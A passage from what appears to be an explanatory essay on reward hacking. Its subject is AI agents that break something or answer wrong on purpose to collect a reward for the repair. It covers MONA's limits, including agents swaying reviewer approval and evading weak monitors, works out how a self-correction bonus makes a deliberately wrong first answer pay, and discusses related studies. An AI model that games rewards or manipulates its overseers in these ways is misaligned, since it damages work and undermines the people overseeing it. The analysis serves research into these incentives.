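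The other weakness is that an overseer may approve a harmful step without foreseeing its consequences. Suppose a programming agent proposes to delete a slow check that looks redundant. The reviewer approves, faulty data gets through, and weeks later the agent earns a reward for cleaning up the data. MONA keeps that reward from strengthening the habit of deleting checks, but the reviewer's approval strengthens it anyway.

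Ordinary training rewards the agent for repairs, so it pushes the agent towards the deletions that create the most repair work. MONA pushes it towards the deletions that look best to the reviewer, which do damage only to the extent that the reviewer is mistaken. I expect MONA to lead to less damage when the reviewer is careful, but the agent's incentive to influence the approval works against this.

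 The paper adds that an agent which explains its actions before the overseer rates them has more opportunity to do so.

MONA also addresses only the incentives created by the training reward. A model may still pursue a hack because of habits from earlier training or a "character" that its developers gave it. If a developer trains several agents with MONA but keeps the ones that collect the most bounties, this selection restores the incentive, as population-based training did for the recommender.

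In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend the method for existing systems. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking, and advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust the monitor, because an agent trained against a weak monitor may learn to evade it.

### Rewards for correcting a first answer

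Training a language model to correct itself creates the incentive in a very simple form, with a wrong first answer as the harm and the correction as the repair. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the model answers a question twice, and the second answer earns a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. The multiplier $\alpha$ is ideally larger than 1. The purpose is to stop the model from settling on one answer and repeating it. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, $\alpha$ is 2, and the training adds everything up and credits it to both answers.

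| First answer | Second answer | Scores | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any $\alpha$ above 1, a model that knows the answer earns the most reward by giving a wrong answer first and the right one second. The bonus resembles the potential-based rewards that fixed the bicycle problem, and it does penalise changing a right answer to a wrong one at the second attempt. But it doesn't penalise the original mistake. If a right first answer also earned $\alpha$, being right twice would earn 4 and the incentive would disappear. It would also disappear if the first answer were credited only with its own score, as in MONA. The reward favours this behaviour under these assumptions, but the calculation is not evidence that the trained models behaved this way.

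In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) found that models trained only for correct final answers increasingly discarded a right answer and then recovered it. This is the closest thing to an observed case, but it is not a manufactured problem by the counterfactual test, because the model gets the same reward whether or not it discards the answer first.

Abbasloo and Cheng's method trains a language model to answer a question, argue against its answer, judge whether the objection is sound, and then give a final answer. The training did not lower the accuracy of first answers, which would have fallen if the models had regularly given wrong first answers in order to correct them.

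Their reward shows how narrow the margin against spoiling the first answer can be. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct ruling on the objection earns 0.4, and a correct final answer earns 1. The final answer earns 2 instead if both the first answer and the objection were wrong, because the model then has to work out something that neither contained. A model that is right throughout gets 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. A model that starts with a wrong answer, correctly rules against a wrong objection and then recovers gets 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. Without the reward for the first answer, the model that recovers would get more, 2.4 compared with 1.4. Spoiling the first answer is also risky, because it earns only 1.4 if the objection contains the right answer.

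Abbasloo and Cheng also cut the route by which training could teach the model to raise weak objections that are easy to dismiss. The model writes the objection, but training never adjusts that turn. The route from the final answer back to the first stays open because training treats the two answers as a single sequence.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a training method that inserts bugs into working software and rewards an agent if all the tests pass after its repair. When a repair fails, the broken result becomes a new bug for another attempt. The designers intended these bugs as exercises in an isolated copy of the software, so they are not evidence of an agent gaming its reward. The design would need care, though, if a reward for the later attempt also counted towards the failed one, because each failure creates another chance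 to earn reward.

Penalising the damage directly can discourage repair. *ReLook* (2025) trains an agent to write web pages and revise them with advice from a model that looks at the result. *ReLook* first penalised revisions that made a page worse, and the agent then revised less often. It replaced the penalty with a rule that accepted a revision only if it scored higher than the best version so far, with up to ten attempts each time. The repair robot similarly turned down a worthwhile job when the penalty for stains was high.

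None of this evidence shows an agent in ordinary use breaking something to earn a reward for fixing it. A direct test would give the same programming agent the same tasks with and without a reward for fixing bugs, and count the bugs it introduces in each case. If the reward raised that number and MONA brought it back down, the result would be much more direct evidence about manufactured problems than the experiments with trivial tests, hidden nationalities or a blocked camera.
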